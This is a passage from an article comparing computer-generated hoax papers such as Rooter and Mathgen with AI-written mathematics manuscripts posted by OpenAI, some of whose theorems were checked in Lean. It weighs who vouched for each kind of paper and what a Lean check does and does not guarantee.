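Both SCIgen and OpenAI's model can turn out papers faster than anyone can read them. The differences are in what stood behind the papers when they appeared:

| | *Rooter* at WMSCI | OpenAI manuscript without Lean code | OpenAI manuscript with its main theorem proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouched for the text | Nobody; its makers knew it was nonsense | OpenAI, with a warning | OpenAI, and anyone who reruns the check |
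| What they checked | Nothing | Enough for OpenAI to post it, but not every step | Every step leading to the formal statement |
| What a pass meant | No reviewer had replied in time | There was no outside test to pass | The formal statement is proved, barring a fault in Lean |

In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said of the previous batch of papers, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results". OpenAI was more cautious in October, when it warned about unformalised results, and the withdrawals soon justified that warning. Correcting its mistakes in public still puts the company in a very different position from three students who hoped nobody would notice theirs before their paper was accepted.

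Anyone can post a file on GitHub, so the manuscripts without Lean code did not pass any check by appearing there. They resemble papers on arXiv, and readers have to judge them by following the proofs or by trusting OpenAI.

A Lean check catches nonsense much more reliably than the referees of earlier hoaxes did. The referee of Marcie Rathke's Mathgen paper asked what its notation meant, and the journal accepted it anyway. Lean would have rejected terms like "almost non-Riemann vector", which nobody has defined. But a hoaxer could define "regular" so that every vector qualifies, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of Proposition 3.3. The proposition would be true but worthless, and someone would have to read the definitions to find that out.
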